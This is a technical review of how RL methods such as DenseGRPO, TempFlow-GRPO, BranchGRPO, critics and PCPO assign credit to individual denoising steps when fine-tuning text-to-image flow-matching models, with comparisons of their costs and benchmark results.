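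Deng and colleagues explain that a step with only negative gains gives training no positive guidance. That can't be the whole reason, because their normalisation subtracts the group's mean gain, so some trajectories get positive advantages even when every gain is negative. Sampler error is a more likely cause. Ideally, the SDE and the ODE give the same distribution of noisy images, so completing them with the ODE should give the same average score at every time, and the average gain should be zero. A loss in every trajectory suggests that the sampler is damaging the image, as the excess noise in Flow-GRPO's update would.

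TP-GRPO, from Tong and colleagues, also normalises each step separately, but it gives extra credit to "turning points". A turning point is a step that moves the score in the direction of the trajectory's overall change, right after a step that moved it the other way. The change from the score before the step to the final score must also be in that direction. TP-GRPO credits the step with this whole remaining change, $r(x_0,c)-\hat r_t$, instead of the step's own gain. For example, if a trajectory's scores are 0.50, 0.45, 0.48, 0.70 and 0.90, the second step gains only 0.03, but it reverses the initial fall, so TP-GRPO credits it with $0.90-0.45=0.45$.

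A stricter version requires the score to end up further in the same direction after the turning point, so the new credit is always larger than the old. The first step has no predecessor, so it qualifies whenever it moves with the overall trend. To stop one sign from dominating, the method keeps equal numbers of positive and negative replacements in each batch and drops the smallest ones.

### Results against Flow-GRPO

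DenseGRPO and TP-GRPO both keep Flow-GRPO's base model, group size and numbers of steps. These are their scores on the rewards they trained on:

| Reward | Flow-GRPO in Deng and colleagues | DenseGRPO | Flow-GRPO in Tong and colleagues | TP-GRPO | TP-GRPO, stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.967 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| Text rendering | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.958 | 0.972 | 0.965 |
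| PickScore | 23.31 | 24.64 | 24.02 | 24.73 | 24.67 |

The gains on GenEval and text rendering are small, partly because the baselines are already near the maximum. PickScore has more room to rise, but the improvement there depends heavily on the baseline. Deng and colleagues use Flow-GRPO's published score of 23.31, which DenseGRPO beats by 1.33. Tong and colleagues retrained Flow-GRPO with a much weaker KL penalty and got 24.02, which TP-GRPO beats by 0.71. The two papers' scores are not strictly comparable, since even the untrained model scores 21.72 in one and 21.44 in the other, but a better-tuned baseline might well narrow DenseGRPO's lead.

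Some of DenseGRPO's lead also comes from the tuned noise. With the ordinary setting of 0.7, it learned less well but still beat Flow-GRPO. Deng and colleagues also compared it with CoCA, which divides the final score among the steps according to how similar the intermediate images are to the finished one. CoCA reached 23.63 on PickScore. DenseGRPO also beat Flow-GRPO on FLUX.1-dev, at 1024 × 1024 resolution, and on the older Stable Diffusion 1.5.

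The published comparisons for TP-GRPO don't include a run with step gains but no turning points, so it is unclear whether the extra credit adds anything.

*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* trained the same base model in four settings. Three used GenEval prompts, with PickScore, ImageReward or UnifiedReward (a vision-language scorer with seven billion parameters) as the reward. The fourth used PickScore with PickScore's own prompts. The paper's method learned faster per training step than the comparison method in all four settings and finished higher in three. It kept its lead when both methods used a cleaner sampler of the same form as Flow-CPS.

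A longer run with GenEval as the reward is harder to interpret. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO scored 0.87 after 400 GPU-hours. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* compares this with 0.72 for Flow-GRPO, a figure it takes from the Flow-GRPO paper. That paper's final score was 0.95, so the 0.72 presumably comes from partway through training. If so, the comparison is about training speed, not the highest score either method can reach.

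Flow-GRPO was less stable than Stepwise-Flow-GRPO in the same experiments. It diverged every time with UnifiedReward, and after about 500 steps with a reward made up of 80% text accuracy and 20% PickScore. Stepwise-Flow-GRPO kept improving with both rewards. Flow-GRPO reached 0.92 and 0.958 on text rendering in the other two papers, so its divergence here probably depends on the particular settings.

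### The added compute

Stepwise-Flow-GRPO needs 50 extra ODE steps for a trajectory of ten denoising steps. A GPU can process many of them in parallel, because the completion of one noisy image doesn't depend on the others. Generation for one training round took 24.4 seconds with PickScore, against 13.7 for Flow-GRPO, and 29.8 seconds against 7.9 with ImageReward. With UnifiedReward it took 136.1 seconds against 56.0, mostly because the large scorer had to run on many more images.

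*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* gives the slowdown as 1.8 to 2.4 times, but its ImageReward figures imply 3.8 times. It also reports that the method needs only a third to half as many rounds to reach a given score and converges 20% to 40% faster in wall-clock time. Even a third as many rounds wouldn't make up for a 3.8-fold slowdown. However, the published timings leave out the network update, so the slowdown for a complete round may be smaller.

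DenseGRPO can run all the ODE steps left in the trajectory. For ten denoising steps, this adds at most 55 steps ($10+9+\dots+1$), about the same as for Stepwise-Flow-GRPO. Twenty training steps took Deng and colleagues 11 GPU-hours with one-step predictions, 13 with two ODE steps and 19 with all remaining steps. Running all remaining steps still gave the best PickScore for the same GPU time. TP-GRPO completes its noisy images in the same way, and it kept a higher PickScore than Flow-GRPO at equal training time. Without a KL penalty, TP-GRPO needed about 700 training steps to reach the reward that Flow-GRPO reached after about 2,300.

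### When the predicted image misleads

The one-step prediction is the average of the possible final images, and its score generally differs from their average score. Scoring it replaces $V(x_t)=\mathbb{E}[r(x_0)\mid x_t]$ with $r(\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t])$. The two are equal if the reward is a linear function of the image, but reward models are far from linear.

Mathematicians call the difference the Jensen gap. For a function of a single variable, *Nonlinear Noise2Noise for Efficient Monte Carlo Denoiser Training* (2025) gives bounds on the gap equal to the variance times a factor that depends on the function's curvature. By the same reasoning, the gap should be widest early in denoising, when one noisy image could still become many different pictures, and should vanish at $t=0$.

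Suppose the prompt asks for one cat, and the noisy image could still become a cat on the left or a cat on the right. Every finished picture would score 0.9, so $V$ is 0.9. The predicted image is an average of these pictures, so it shows two faint cats and scores 0.4. If the next random draw settles on the left, the prediction sharpens and its score rises to 0.8. If the draw leaves both positions possible, the score stays at 0.4. The gains are 0.4 and 0, even though both draws lead to equally good pictures. Training on these gains would teach the generator to commit to a position early without improving its images.

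Blurred predictions also differ from the clear images that developers use to train reward models. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that this makes ordinary scorers unreliable at high noise. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) likewise found that one-step predictions from early steps often differ greatly from any real image.

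DenseGRPO most directly tests how this affects training. With one-step predictions, it did worse than Flow-GRPO, so a poor signal for each step was worse than a single score for all of them. Two ODE steps gave better results, and the full completion gave the best. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* is inconsistent about how many steps are needed. Its main text reports that one to three ODE steps give noisy scores that harm training, but its appendix compares two, five and eight and finds hardly any difference. One step is clearly too few, but it is still uncertain whether two are enough.

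Several ODE steps remove most of the blur, but the completed image's score can still be far from $V$. If half of the possible images have the right number of objects and score 1, and the other half score 0, then $V$ is 0.5 while the completed image scores either 0 or 1. A tiny random change can switch the score from one to the other, for a gain of 1 or −1. This matters most for rewards that change abruptly, such as those based on counting objects.

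Deng and colleagues checked their scores by plotting the PickScore of the completed images along several trajectories. They concluded that the estimates are accurate because the scores stayed close to the final ones and the trajectories kept the same order at every step. But training uses the differences between neighbouring scores. If the scores barely change along a trajectory, an error that looks small on the plot can be larger than those differences. The trajectories would also keep the same order if the initial noise had determined most of the outcome.

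### What a step's own gain leaves out

Even a sharp prediction gives the right credit only if its score behaves like $V$. The earlier decomposition of the final score showed that the correct update for a step averages $g_t$, the gradient of the step's log-probability, times the change in $V$. When the gain takes the place of that change, the average update is off by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[g_t\,\hat\delta_t\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[g_t\,\delta_t\big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[g_t\,\big(\hat r_{t'}-V(x_{t'})\big)\Big]$$

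The score before the step, $\hat r_t$, has dropped out because it is fixed before the random draw. It works as a baseline and causes no bias, however inaccurate it is. An error in the score after the step also causes no bias if it is the same for every draw. Only errors that vary with the draw cause bias, as in the example of the cat. More images won't remove this bias, though they would reduce the noise from a shared final score.

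If $\hat r$ equaled $V$, a step's own gain would already include its delayed effects, because $V$ accounts for what is likely to happen later. An imperfect score can miss some of those effects. Crediting each step with the entire remaining change, $r(x_0,c)-\hat r_t$, would avoid this bias but bring back the noise from all later steps.

*Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* also tested a version that credits each step with later gains, multiplied by 0.95 for each step of delay. With ten steps, even the most distant gain keeps 63% of its weight. This version did no better than crediting each step only with its own gain, so delayed effects may not matter much for PickScore on GenEval prompts. Because this version brings back most of the noise from later steps, the result also suggests that part of the method's benefit comes from subtracting $\hat r_t$ rather than from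 ignoring what happens later.

The paper also cites a theorem that maximising the gain at each step is nearly optimal if the reward never falls along the way and shows diminishing returns. The scores in the paper's own example trajectories dip and recover, which violates the first condition, and the paper does not check the second.

TP-GRPO only partly accounts for delayed effects. Tong and colleagues prove that the credit for a turning point always has the same sign as the step's own gain. Their method can therefore give more credit to a step that started a long improvement, but a step that raises the score at once and does damage later still gets positive credit.

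### Scorers trained on noisy images

Training a scorer on noisy images avoids having to score the average picture. If a network learns to predict the final score from $x_t$ by minimising the squared error, its optimal prediction is the average score of the possible clean images, which is $V$ for the distribution it trained on. But most such scorers learn from human preferences between pairs of images, so their outputs resemble $V$ only loosely.

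Step-aware preference optimization (SPO), which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early attempt at judging intermediate images. Its scorer is a version of PickScore that also takes the time step as input. The sampler draws several possible next images from the same noisy one, so any difference between them comes from that step. Training then makes the preferred image more likely than the rejected one. According to *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization*, SPO still has to predict a clean image and decode it into pixels before scoring. SPO's scorer was so inaccurate at high noise that the method left out the noisiest quarter of the time scale.

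That paper's Latent Reward Model scores the noisy compressed code directly. It reuses the image network and text encoder of a diffusion model, which already handle noisy images because of their pretraining. The researchers take pairs of images from Pick-a-Pic, add equally strong noise to both, and train the model to pick the one people preferred. With this model they could train the generator on 95% of the time scale, and they report that training with SPO took 2.5 to 3.5 times as long.

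Adding noise can make the preference label wrong, though. People may have chosen an image for its fine detail, which noise hides first. If the rejected image followed the prompt better, it may be the better of the two at high noise. Such conflicts are common in Pick-a-Pic, where the chosen image scored lower than the rejected one on automatic measures of aesthetic quality, prompt agreement, or both in more than 70% of pairs. The researchers therefore kept only the 168,539 of 511,840 pairs in which the chosen image was at least as good on two measures of prompt agreement and not much worse in aesthetics.

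*Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) handles the same problem by treating preferences as less certain when there is more noise. A noisy pair then has less influence on the scorer, and its label doesn't need to be exactly right. *Latent Reward Registers for Diffusion Preference Alignment* (2026) tested several such scorers on pairs of images noised to $t=0.8$, and its own model predicted human choices best on three of four benchmarks. These tests use noised versions of existing images, but during training the scorer has to judge a noisy image by what a particular generator will turn it into. *VaLoP* (2026) explains that at high noise, $x_t$ contains little information about the final image, so the scorer defaults to the average reward of its training data, which can differ from the average for the generator.

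In *Dense Latent Reward Alignment for Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models*, Khan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer called DeFlowCritic on about 5,000 clean images. Each image has one correct prompt and four to seven prompts with deliberate errors. For a picture of a pink cat and yellow scissors, the target score is 1 for the correct prompt, 0.75 for a prompt with one wrong colour, and 0 for a prompt with both objects wrong. When training the generator, they normalised the score at each step directly, without taking differences between steps.

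Their comparison uses Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and two benchmarks on which neither the scorer nor the generator had trained. "Fast" means training without classifier-free guidance or a KL penalty:

| Training | GenEval2 | T2I-CompBench++ | HPSv3 on GenEval2 prompts | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.10 | 52.37 | 6.66 | – |
| Flow-GRPO, GenEval reward | 23.40 | 59.44 | 7.13 | 1 |
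| Fast Flow-GRPO, GenEval reward | 22.70 | 58.64 | 4.45 | 0.1 |
| Fast Flow-GRPO, DeFlowCritic | 21.44 | 59.37 | 8.07 | 0.1 |

The tenfold saving in time comes from the fast settings, since Flow-GRPO with its usual final reward is just as quick under them. DeFlowCritic improves quality, with an HPSv3 score of 8.07 against 4.45, but loses some accuracy on GenEval2. Scoring every step may have little to do with these differences. The new scorer was also trained on carefully selected images, so it rewards different things than GenEval does, and the comparison has no run that uses DeFlowCritic on the final image alone. Khan and colleagues criticise DenseGRPO as computationally demanding, but left it out of this comparison.

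DeFlowCritic also still relies on prediction. Khan and colleagues trust its scores most at around $t=0.6$, so they first move noisier images to that point with a short ODE run and score them there. *VaLoP* steers a generator with the gradient of a value model. It similarly evaluates the model at a later, less noisy state, where the model is far more accurate, and carries the gradient back to the noisier state.

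## Isolating, valuing and weighting single steps

Several methods score only finished images, which avoids judging predictions made partway through generation, but they still treat the denoising steps differently from one another. Some compare images that have the same history up to one step. Others train a critic to estimate the value function $V(x_t)$ and subtract its estimate from the final score. The methods that need the least compute give every step the same score and change only how much each step counts in the update.

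### Adding noise at one step

*TempFlow-GRPO* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026) confines the randomness to one step at a time. The generator follows the deterministic ODE from the initial noise to some time $t$, takes a single SDE step with fresh noise, and finishes the image with the ODE. Repeating the noisy step with new draws produces several finished images from the same intermediate one. Nothing after the noisy step is random, so any difference in score between these images comes from that step's draw. The method branches in this way at every step in turn and computes each step's advantages from its own set of finished images.

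He and colleagues state as a theorem that all improvement that depends on the network's weights is attributable to the branching step. This claim is too strong, because the ODE steps before and after the branching step use the same network and also affect the score. The guarantee covers only the differences between branches, which are all that GRPO requires.

With ten equally important steps, averaging away the noise in a shared score takes about ten times as many images. Branching removes the noise directly, but sampling takes longer. One branch at each of ten steps requires 55 network calls, 5.5 times the 10 needed for an ordinary Flow-GRPO image. He and colleagues put the ratio at about 4.5, which leaves out the noisy steps themselves. Both ratios are well below the tenfold increase needed for averaging, and the network update takes no more compute than before. But the reward model has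 to score about ten times as many images, which matters if it is a large vision-language model.

TempFlow-GRPO gets its finished images from the same kind of ODE completion that DenseGRPO scores. DenseGRPO subtracts the scores of successive points on one noisy trajectory, while TempFlow-GRPO compares alternatives at the same point. Both methods score a point as if the remaining steps were deterministic. This differs from $V$ under the fully noisy sampler but is close to how people use the finished generator.

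A group in TempFlow-GRPO has 24 images per step, six branches from each of four initial noises. The advantages depend on which of these images the algorithm compares. Suppose three branches from one initial noise score 0.88, 0.90 and 0.92, and three from another score 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62. If all six form one group, the advantages are about 0.86, 0.99 and 1.13 for the first three and −1.13, −0.99 and −0.86 for the others, which mostly reflects the difference between the initial noises. If each initial noise has its own group, which He and colleagues call a seed group, both sets get −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and these advantages reflect only the branching step.

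To measure how much each step matters, He and colleagues added noise at one step at a time for 200 prompts. The spread in PickScore was greatest in the first few steps and close to zero in the last few. Normalising each small group divides by the standard deviation, which makes these tiny late differences look as large as the early ones. TempFlow-GRPO therefore multiplies each step's loss by $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$, the size of the noise added there, after rescaling these factors to average 1. The noise size closely followed the measured spread.

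With GenEval as the reward, TempFlow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score to 0.97 after 3,800 training steps. Flow-GRPO had reached 0.88 by then and needed 5,600 steps to reach 0.95, which TempFlow-GRPO passed at about 2,000. Comparing by training steps favors TempFlow-GRPO because each of its steps involves more sampling. But it also learned faster per GPU-hour, and at higher resolutions it matched Flow-GRPO's final score in 33% to 50% of the training time.

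Branching accounts for only part of the improvement. After 1,200 steps on GenEval, the noise weighting added about 10 percentage points, branching about 5 and seed groups about 2. The weighting also helped in a test without branching, where it required no extra computation.

### A tree with shared early steps

*BranchGRPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also branches from intermediate images, but it keeps the SDE throughout and lets the branches split again. All images for a prompt start from the same initial noise. In the default setting, every branch splits in two at steps 0, 3, 6 and 9 of a 20-step trajectory, which gives 16 finished images. These images share computation until their branches split, so the generator needs 13.68 network calls per image instead of 20.

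At a split, the two children receive partly shared noise:

$$\xi_b = \frac{\xi_0 + s\,\eta_b}{\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

Here both children share $\xi_0$, but each has its own newly sampled $\eta_b$. Each $\xi_b$ on its own is still standard Gaussian noise, so every finished image has the same distribution as one from ordinary SDE sampling. The setting $s$ controls how similar the children are, since their noises have a correlation of $1/(1+s^2)$. In the experiments, $s=4$ worked best, which gives a correlation of about 0.06. Lower values slowed learning, and $s=8$ made early training unstable.

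The value of an intermediate image in the tree is then an average of the scores of all finished images that descend from it. A plain average is an unbiased estimate of $V$ at that point, and its variance falls as the number of descendants grows. Li and colleagues instead give more weight to descendants that the sampler was more likely to produce. This introduces some bias, because likely images already turn up more often in the sample. In their test, training was steadier with the weighted average, and the final HPS score was 0.363, against 0.361 for the plain average.

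BranchGRPO next normalises these values across all images at the same depth of the tree. A small tree with four finished images shows what this means for credit. Suppose the first child's descendants score 0.9 and 0.7, and the second child's score 0.6 and 0.4. With plain averaging, the children have values of 0.8 and 0.5, and the first split gets advantages of 1 and −1. At the second split, the two ways of grouping give different answers:

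| Final score | Parent's value | Advantage within the whole depth | Advantage against the sibling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.28 | −1 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.28 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | −1.39 | −1 |

The image that scores 0.7 took the worse branch at the second split, but depth-wise normalisation rewards that choice because the branch taken at the first split was good. Comparing siblings would isolate the effect of the second split. The variance proof in *BranchGRPO* uses a sibling baseline, although the algorithm normalises over the whole depth. Credit from earlier splits averages out in the long run, but it adds noise in the meantime.

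BranchGRPO's "step-level" signal is also coarser than one score per step. Between two splits, an intermediate image keeps the same descendants, so all steps in that stretch get the same credit. After the last split, each intermediate image leads to only one final image. With splits at steps 0, 3, 6 and 9, the final eleven steps therefore share a single score, much as in Flow-GRPO. The improvement is in the signal for the early steps, where most of the variation in PickScore arose in TempFlow-GRPO's measurements.

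To save more time, Li and colleagues leave some steps out of the network update after computing all the advantages. Depth pruning skips a window of four steps, which starts at the last split and moves later as training goes on. Width pruning keeps only some of the finished images, for example the better of each final pair. They tested the variants on FLUX.1-dev with HPS as the reward. ImageReward was not part of the training:

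| Method | Network calls per image in sampling | Calls per image in the update | Seconds per iteration | HPS | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | – | – | 0.313 | 1.112 |
| DanceGRPO | 20 | 20 | 698 | 0.360 | 1.612 |
| DanceGRPO, 60% of steps | 20 | 12 | 469 | 0.353 | 1.517 |
| MixGRPO | 20 | 5 | 289 | 0.359 | 1.594 |
| BranchGRPO | 13.68 | 13.68 | 493 | 0.363 | 1.603 |
| BranchGRPO, width pruning | 13.68 | 8.625 | 314 | 0.364 | 1.609 |
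| BranchGRPO, depth pruning | 13.68 | 8.625 | 314 | 0.369 | 1.625 |
| BranchGRPO-Mix | 13.68 | 4.25 | 148 | 0.363 | 1.598 |

BranchGRPO trains much faster than DanceGRPO, with only small differences in quality. The abstract of *BranchGRPO* reports an improvement of up to 16% over DanceGRPO, but the best variant's HPS is only 2.5% higher. The 16% figure fits the gain over the untrained model, most of which DanceGRPO also achieves. Without pruning, BranchGRPO scores slightly below DanceGRPO on ImageReward. The best reason to use a tree is therefore to reach similar quality sooner, and this advantage grows with the group size. One training step with 81 images took 680 seconds, against more than 3,500 for DanceGRPO.

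TreeGRPO, the method with the reported 2.4-fold speed-up, likewise builds a tree of continuations and derives its advantages from it.

### Noise in a short window

*MixGRPO* (2025) uses the SDE inside a short window of steps and the ODE everywhere else, so it adds noise at several steps but not the whole trajectory. It updates the network only on the steps in the window. During training, the window moves from the noisy end of the trajectory towards the finished image, eventually covering every step.

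The narrower window improves credit assignment as well as speed. If a group of images shares the same initial noise and all 20 steps are noisy and equally important, the scatter from the other 19 steps has about 4.4 times the standard deviation of one step's signal. With only five noisy steps, the ratio is 2. The window saves time in the update but not in sampling, because every image still needs all its ODE steps. BranchGRPO-Mix, the fastest variant in the table, combines such a window with a tree.

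Training on fewer steps without moving the window is more likely to hurt results. When He and colleagues updated only the first four or six steps, the final PickScore was lower than when they updated all of them, even with branching and weighting. *PCPO* (Lee and Ye, 2025) updated half of the steps when training Stable Diffusion 1.5 for aesthetic quality. Each epoch took 58% of the usual time, but at the same reward the images were visibly worse and less varied.

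*Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models* (2025) spends more computation on each noisy step instead. Its method, Granular-GRPO or G²RPO, finishes an image several times after the noisy step, using a different step size each time, so that the credit depends less on one particular way of completing the image. In the paper's example, the ordinary completions take 100 denoising steps, and completions with steps two and three times as long bring the total to 184. The paper reports the overhead as 45.7%, but that is the extra work as a share of the total. Relative to the ordinary completions it is 84%. (The rounding rule in the paper actually gives 79 extra steps instead of 84.)

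### Learning the expected score

A critic replaces the comparison group with a prediction. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026) build a critic by copying the pretrained generator and adding a small head that turns its internal features into one number, $V_\phi(x_t,t,c)$. The critic takes the noisy compressed code as input, so it needs neither a predicted clean image nor a decoder.

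To train the critic, they sample complete trajectories, score the finished images, and use the final score as the target for every noisy image along the way:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(V_\phi(x_t,t,c)-r(x_0,c)\big)^2\Big]$$

With enough data, the critic approaches the current generator's value function, so it avoids the Jensen gap of one-step predictions. Unlike a scorer trained on other people's images, it also learns from what this generator goes on to produce.

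The usual way to turn such estimates into advantages is generalised advantage estimation. It gives a step its own change in value and adds later changes with a weight that shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ for each step of delay. With $\lambda=0$, only the step's own change $\delta_t$ remains, which minimises the noise but lets the critic's errors distort the update. With $\lambda=1$, all later changes count fully and their sum collapses to

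$$A_t=r(x_0,c)-V_\phi(x_t,t,c)$$

Liang and colleagues choose $\lambda=1$. The critic then serves only as a baseline, so its errors cause no bias, but later steps still add noise to each step's signal. In a ten-step trajectory with equal contributions, a perfect critic would remove all the noise from the last step's signal, since nothing random comes after it. The first step's signal would still contain noise from the other nine. The critic therefore removes the effects of the initial noise and earlier steps, but it does not isolate a single step as branching does.

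A critic also makes groups unnecessary. Liang and colleagues make one image per prompt and let the critic supply the baseline. They kept the number of images per iteration equal by using more prompts, trained without classifier-free guidance, and gave each method 300 iterations. GRPO's settings came from DanceGRPO:

| Reward | GRPO, SD 1.5 | Critic, SD 1.5 | GRPO, SD 3.5 Medium | Critic, SD 3.5 Medium |
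|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.3342 | 0.3431 | 0.3006 | 0.3029 |
| HPS | 0.3779 | 0.3912 | 0.3604 | 0.3642 |
| PickScore | 0.2406 | 0.2458 | 0.2304 | 0.2320 |
| GenEval | 0.5888 | 0.6392 | 0.9620 | 0.9758 |
| Text rendering | 0.2518 | 0.2648 | 0.5653 | 0.5876 |

The critic won on every reward with both generators, but some margins are only about 1%, and the paper doesn't report repeated runs or compare total training time with GRPO. When the generators were trained on CLIP, HPS and GenEval together, however, GRPO was ahead in three of six comparisons. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the critic scored 0.924 on GenEval against GRPO's 0.771, but 0.313 on HPS against 0.339.

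The ablations help explain why image researchers had mostly avoided critics. Earlier critics usually judged predictions of the clean image, which are blurry at early steps and make ordinary scorers unreliable. Liang and colleagues tested three such critics on Stable Diffusion 1.5, based on CLIP, BLIP and the HPS model itself. Training with them gave HPS scores of 0.332, 0.361 and 0.350, all below GRPO's 0.378. They were also slower than the latent critic. Computing the values took 28 to 35 seconds instead of 10, and a training step took 52 to 86 seconds instead of 20.

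Even the latent critic beats GRPO only if it is trained well. It is copied from a network that made image-sized predictions, so the single number it now outputs is badly scaled at first. Liang and colleagues therefore train the critic alone for a few iterations before they update the generator. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with GenEval, 15 of these iterations gave a final score of 0.639, while skipping them gave 0.542, below GRPO's 0.589. With 100 iterations, the score was only 0.593. When the time $t$ was not fed directly into the critic's head, the HPS score on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium fell from 0.364 to 0.350, again below GRPO.

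Even if critic errors cause no bias, a bad baseline still adds variance, which could explain these failures. GRPO gets each prompt's typical score from the group, while a critic has to learn which prompts are hard. Until it does, prompt difficulty affects the advantages, and with one image per prompt there is no other way to remove that effect.

### Weights that come from the sampler

Equal advantages do not give equal influence to all steps. Lee and Ye trace this to the formula for the probability ratio $\rho$. For a flow-matching sampler, they write its logarithm as

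$$\log\rho_t=-\Big[w_t\,(v_\theta-v_{\text{old}})\cdot\epsilon+\tfrac12\big\lVert w_t\,(v_\theta-v_{\text{old}})\big\rVert^2\Big],\qquad w_t=\frac{\sqrt{\Delta t}}{\sigma_t}\Big(1+\frac{(1-t)\,\sigma_t^2}{2t}\Big)$$

The coefficient $w_t$ measures how far a change in the predicted velocity shifts the mean of the next image, in units of the noise added there. When the noise is small, even a small shift changes the probability a lot. With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, $w_t$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\Delta t\,(1-t)/t}$. With ten equal steps and $a=0.7$, it is about 0.19 at $t=0.9$ and 1.69 at $t=0.1$. For the same advantage and random draw, the gradient on the predicted velocity is therefore about nine times as large at the late step. In the DDIM sampler that DDPO uses, the weights differ by orders of magnitude. Steps with large weights also reach the clipping limit more often, so training discards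 more of their samples.

Lee and Ye call this disproportionate credit assignment, but the imbalance mainly affects single samples. On average, small noise also has little effect on the final score. Averaging over the Gaussian draw multiplies $w_t$ by $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$, and for Flow-GRPO the product is $(1+a^2/2)\,\Delta t$. Without clipping, a shared score therefore gives equally long steps equal weight in the average update, apart from how strongly the score responds to changes at each step. The scatter around that average is still nine times larger at $t=0.1$, because $w_t$ also multiplies all the randomness from other steps.

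Proportionate Credit Policy Optimization (PCPO) makes each step's influence proportional to its length. For flow-matching models, it leaves the sampler unchanged and replaces $w_t$ in the training objective with $\zeta\,\Delta t$, where $\zeta$ is the sum of the original weights, so the total weight stays the same. For DDIM, it slightly adjusts the noise at each step to make all the weights equal. PCPO also replaces $\rho-1$ with $\log\rho$ in the objective to reduce rounding errors. The updates are small enough that the two never differed by more than 1.2%.

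The correction reached a given reward in fewer epochs in every comparison:

| Baseline | Reward | Epochs, baseline | Epochs, PCPO | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | Aesthetics | 147 | 118 | 20% |
| DDPO | BERTScore | 191 | 146 | 24% |
| DanceGRPO, SD 1.4 | HPS | 236 | 188 | 20% |
| DanceGRPO, FLUX.1-dev | HPS | 209 | 148 | 29% |

Lee and Ye report these as speed-ups of 25% to 41% because they divide by the smaller number of epochs. People also preferred the FLUX images from PCPO after 120 epochs to those from DanceGRPO after 180 or 240. On prompts from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions, PCPO's FLUX model scored higher on ImageReward (1.14 against 1.07) but slightly lower on CLIPScore (0.369 against 0.373), although the paper describes PCPO as ahead on every measure.

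PCPO and TempFlow-GRPO appear to disagree about which steps deserve more weight. TempFlow-GRPO presents its weighting as extra emphasis on noisy early steps. PCPO tested extra emphasis on noisy steps with DanceGRPO's sampler and found a brief speed-up, followed by worse results than with the original weights. DanceGRPO adds noise at a constant rate and takes its shortest steps early, so $w_t$ grows roughly with $\sqrt{\Delta t}$. The original weights therefore already give short early steps more weight than their length warrants, and PCPO shifts weight towards the later steps.

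The formulas agree, however, because TempFlow-GRPO's factor $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$ turns Flow-GRPO's $w_t$ into a constant times $\Delta t$, which is the weighting PCPO recommends. For other samplers, He and colleagues derive a general factor with the same result. Proportional weighting favours early steps under one sampler and late steps under another, and it has sped up training with both. This suggests that the benefit comes from less scatter and clipping, and that early steps don't always need more weight.

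Whether the weighting causes bias depends on the advantages. With one shared score, it reduces noise but moves the average update away from the gradient of the expected score. TempFlow-GRPO instead normalises the branches at each step, which cancels the small effect of small noise but leaves $w_t$ in place. Late steps would then dominate the average, and the weighting corrects this.

Weighting steps by a fixed rule predates both methods. In *A Dense Reward View on Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion with Preference* (2024), Yang, Chen and Zhou used a discount factor to favour the early steps when training on preferences between images. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, for example, the tenth step counts 39% as much as the first, and the fiftieth less than 1%. The discount reflects a general belief about when images take shape and, unlike the later corrections, does not depend on the sampler's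 coefficients.

### Cost, bias, variance and tuning

| Approach | Cost | Bias | Noise it removes | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching at single steps | About five times the sampling and ten times the scoring | Measures a step's effect with the other steps deterministic | All other steps; initial noise if groups share it | Number of initial noises and branches |
| Tree with shared early steps | About a third less sampling in BranchGRPO | None from plain averages; some from weighting by probability | Part of the noise from later steps, by averaging, but none after the last split | Split points, similarity of branches, pruning |
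| Critic with $\lambda=1$ | A second network and a period of pretraining | None from errors in the baseline | Initial noise and earlier steps | Critic's design, learning rate and pretraining |
| Fixed weights | Almost none | Shifts emphasis between steps if they share one score | Excess scatter from steps with large coefficients | Almost none; follows from the sampler |

No published experiment compares all of these approaches under the same conditions. The critic study used ordinary GRPO as its baseline, without branching or corrected weights, and its 1% margin on HPS could easily disappear against a stronger baseline.

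Fixed weights are the sensible first change because they need only a few lines of code and can be combined with any of the other methods. They also brought a larger gain than branching in the GenEval ablation by He and colleagues. The next choice depends on which part of training takes the most time. If it is sampling, a tree saves work but a noisy window does not. If it is the network update, a window or pruning helps more. Branching at every step suits fast scorers such as PickScore but becomes slow with a scorer of several billion parameters. A critic makes most sense when a developer wants to cover many prompts with one image each and has the memory for a second network. It is also the hardest method to get right. In the published tests, leaving out either the pretraining or the time input made it worse than GRPO.

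## Training methods that need no credit for single steps

The methods so far assign credit to each denoising step in the trajectory that produced an image. Two other families of methods avoid this. One discards the trajectory once the image is finished and trains on noisy copies of the image. The other uses a differentiable reward model to calculate directly how the image should change to score higher.

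### Learning from noisy copies of finished images

Xue, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Advantage Weighted Matching*, keep the pretraining loss, with the velocity $v=x_1-x_0$ as its target, but apply it to the generator's own images. Their method, AWM, multiplies each image's loss by its advantage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AWM}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[A(x_0,c)\,\lVert v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-v\rVert^2\Big],\qquad x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1$$

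A good image pulls the network's prediction towards its own velocity, and a bad one pushes the prediction away.

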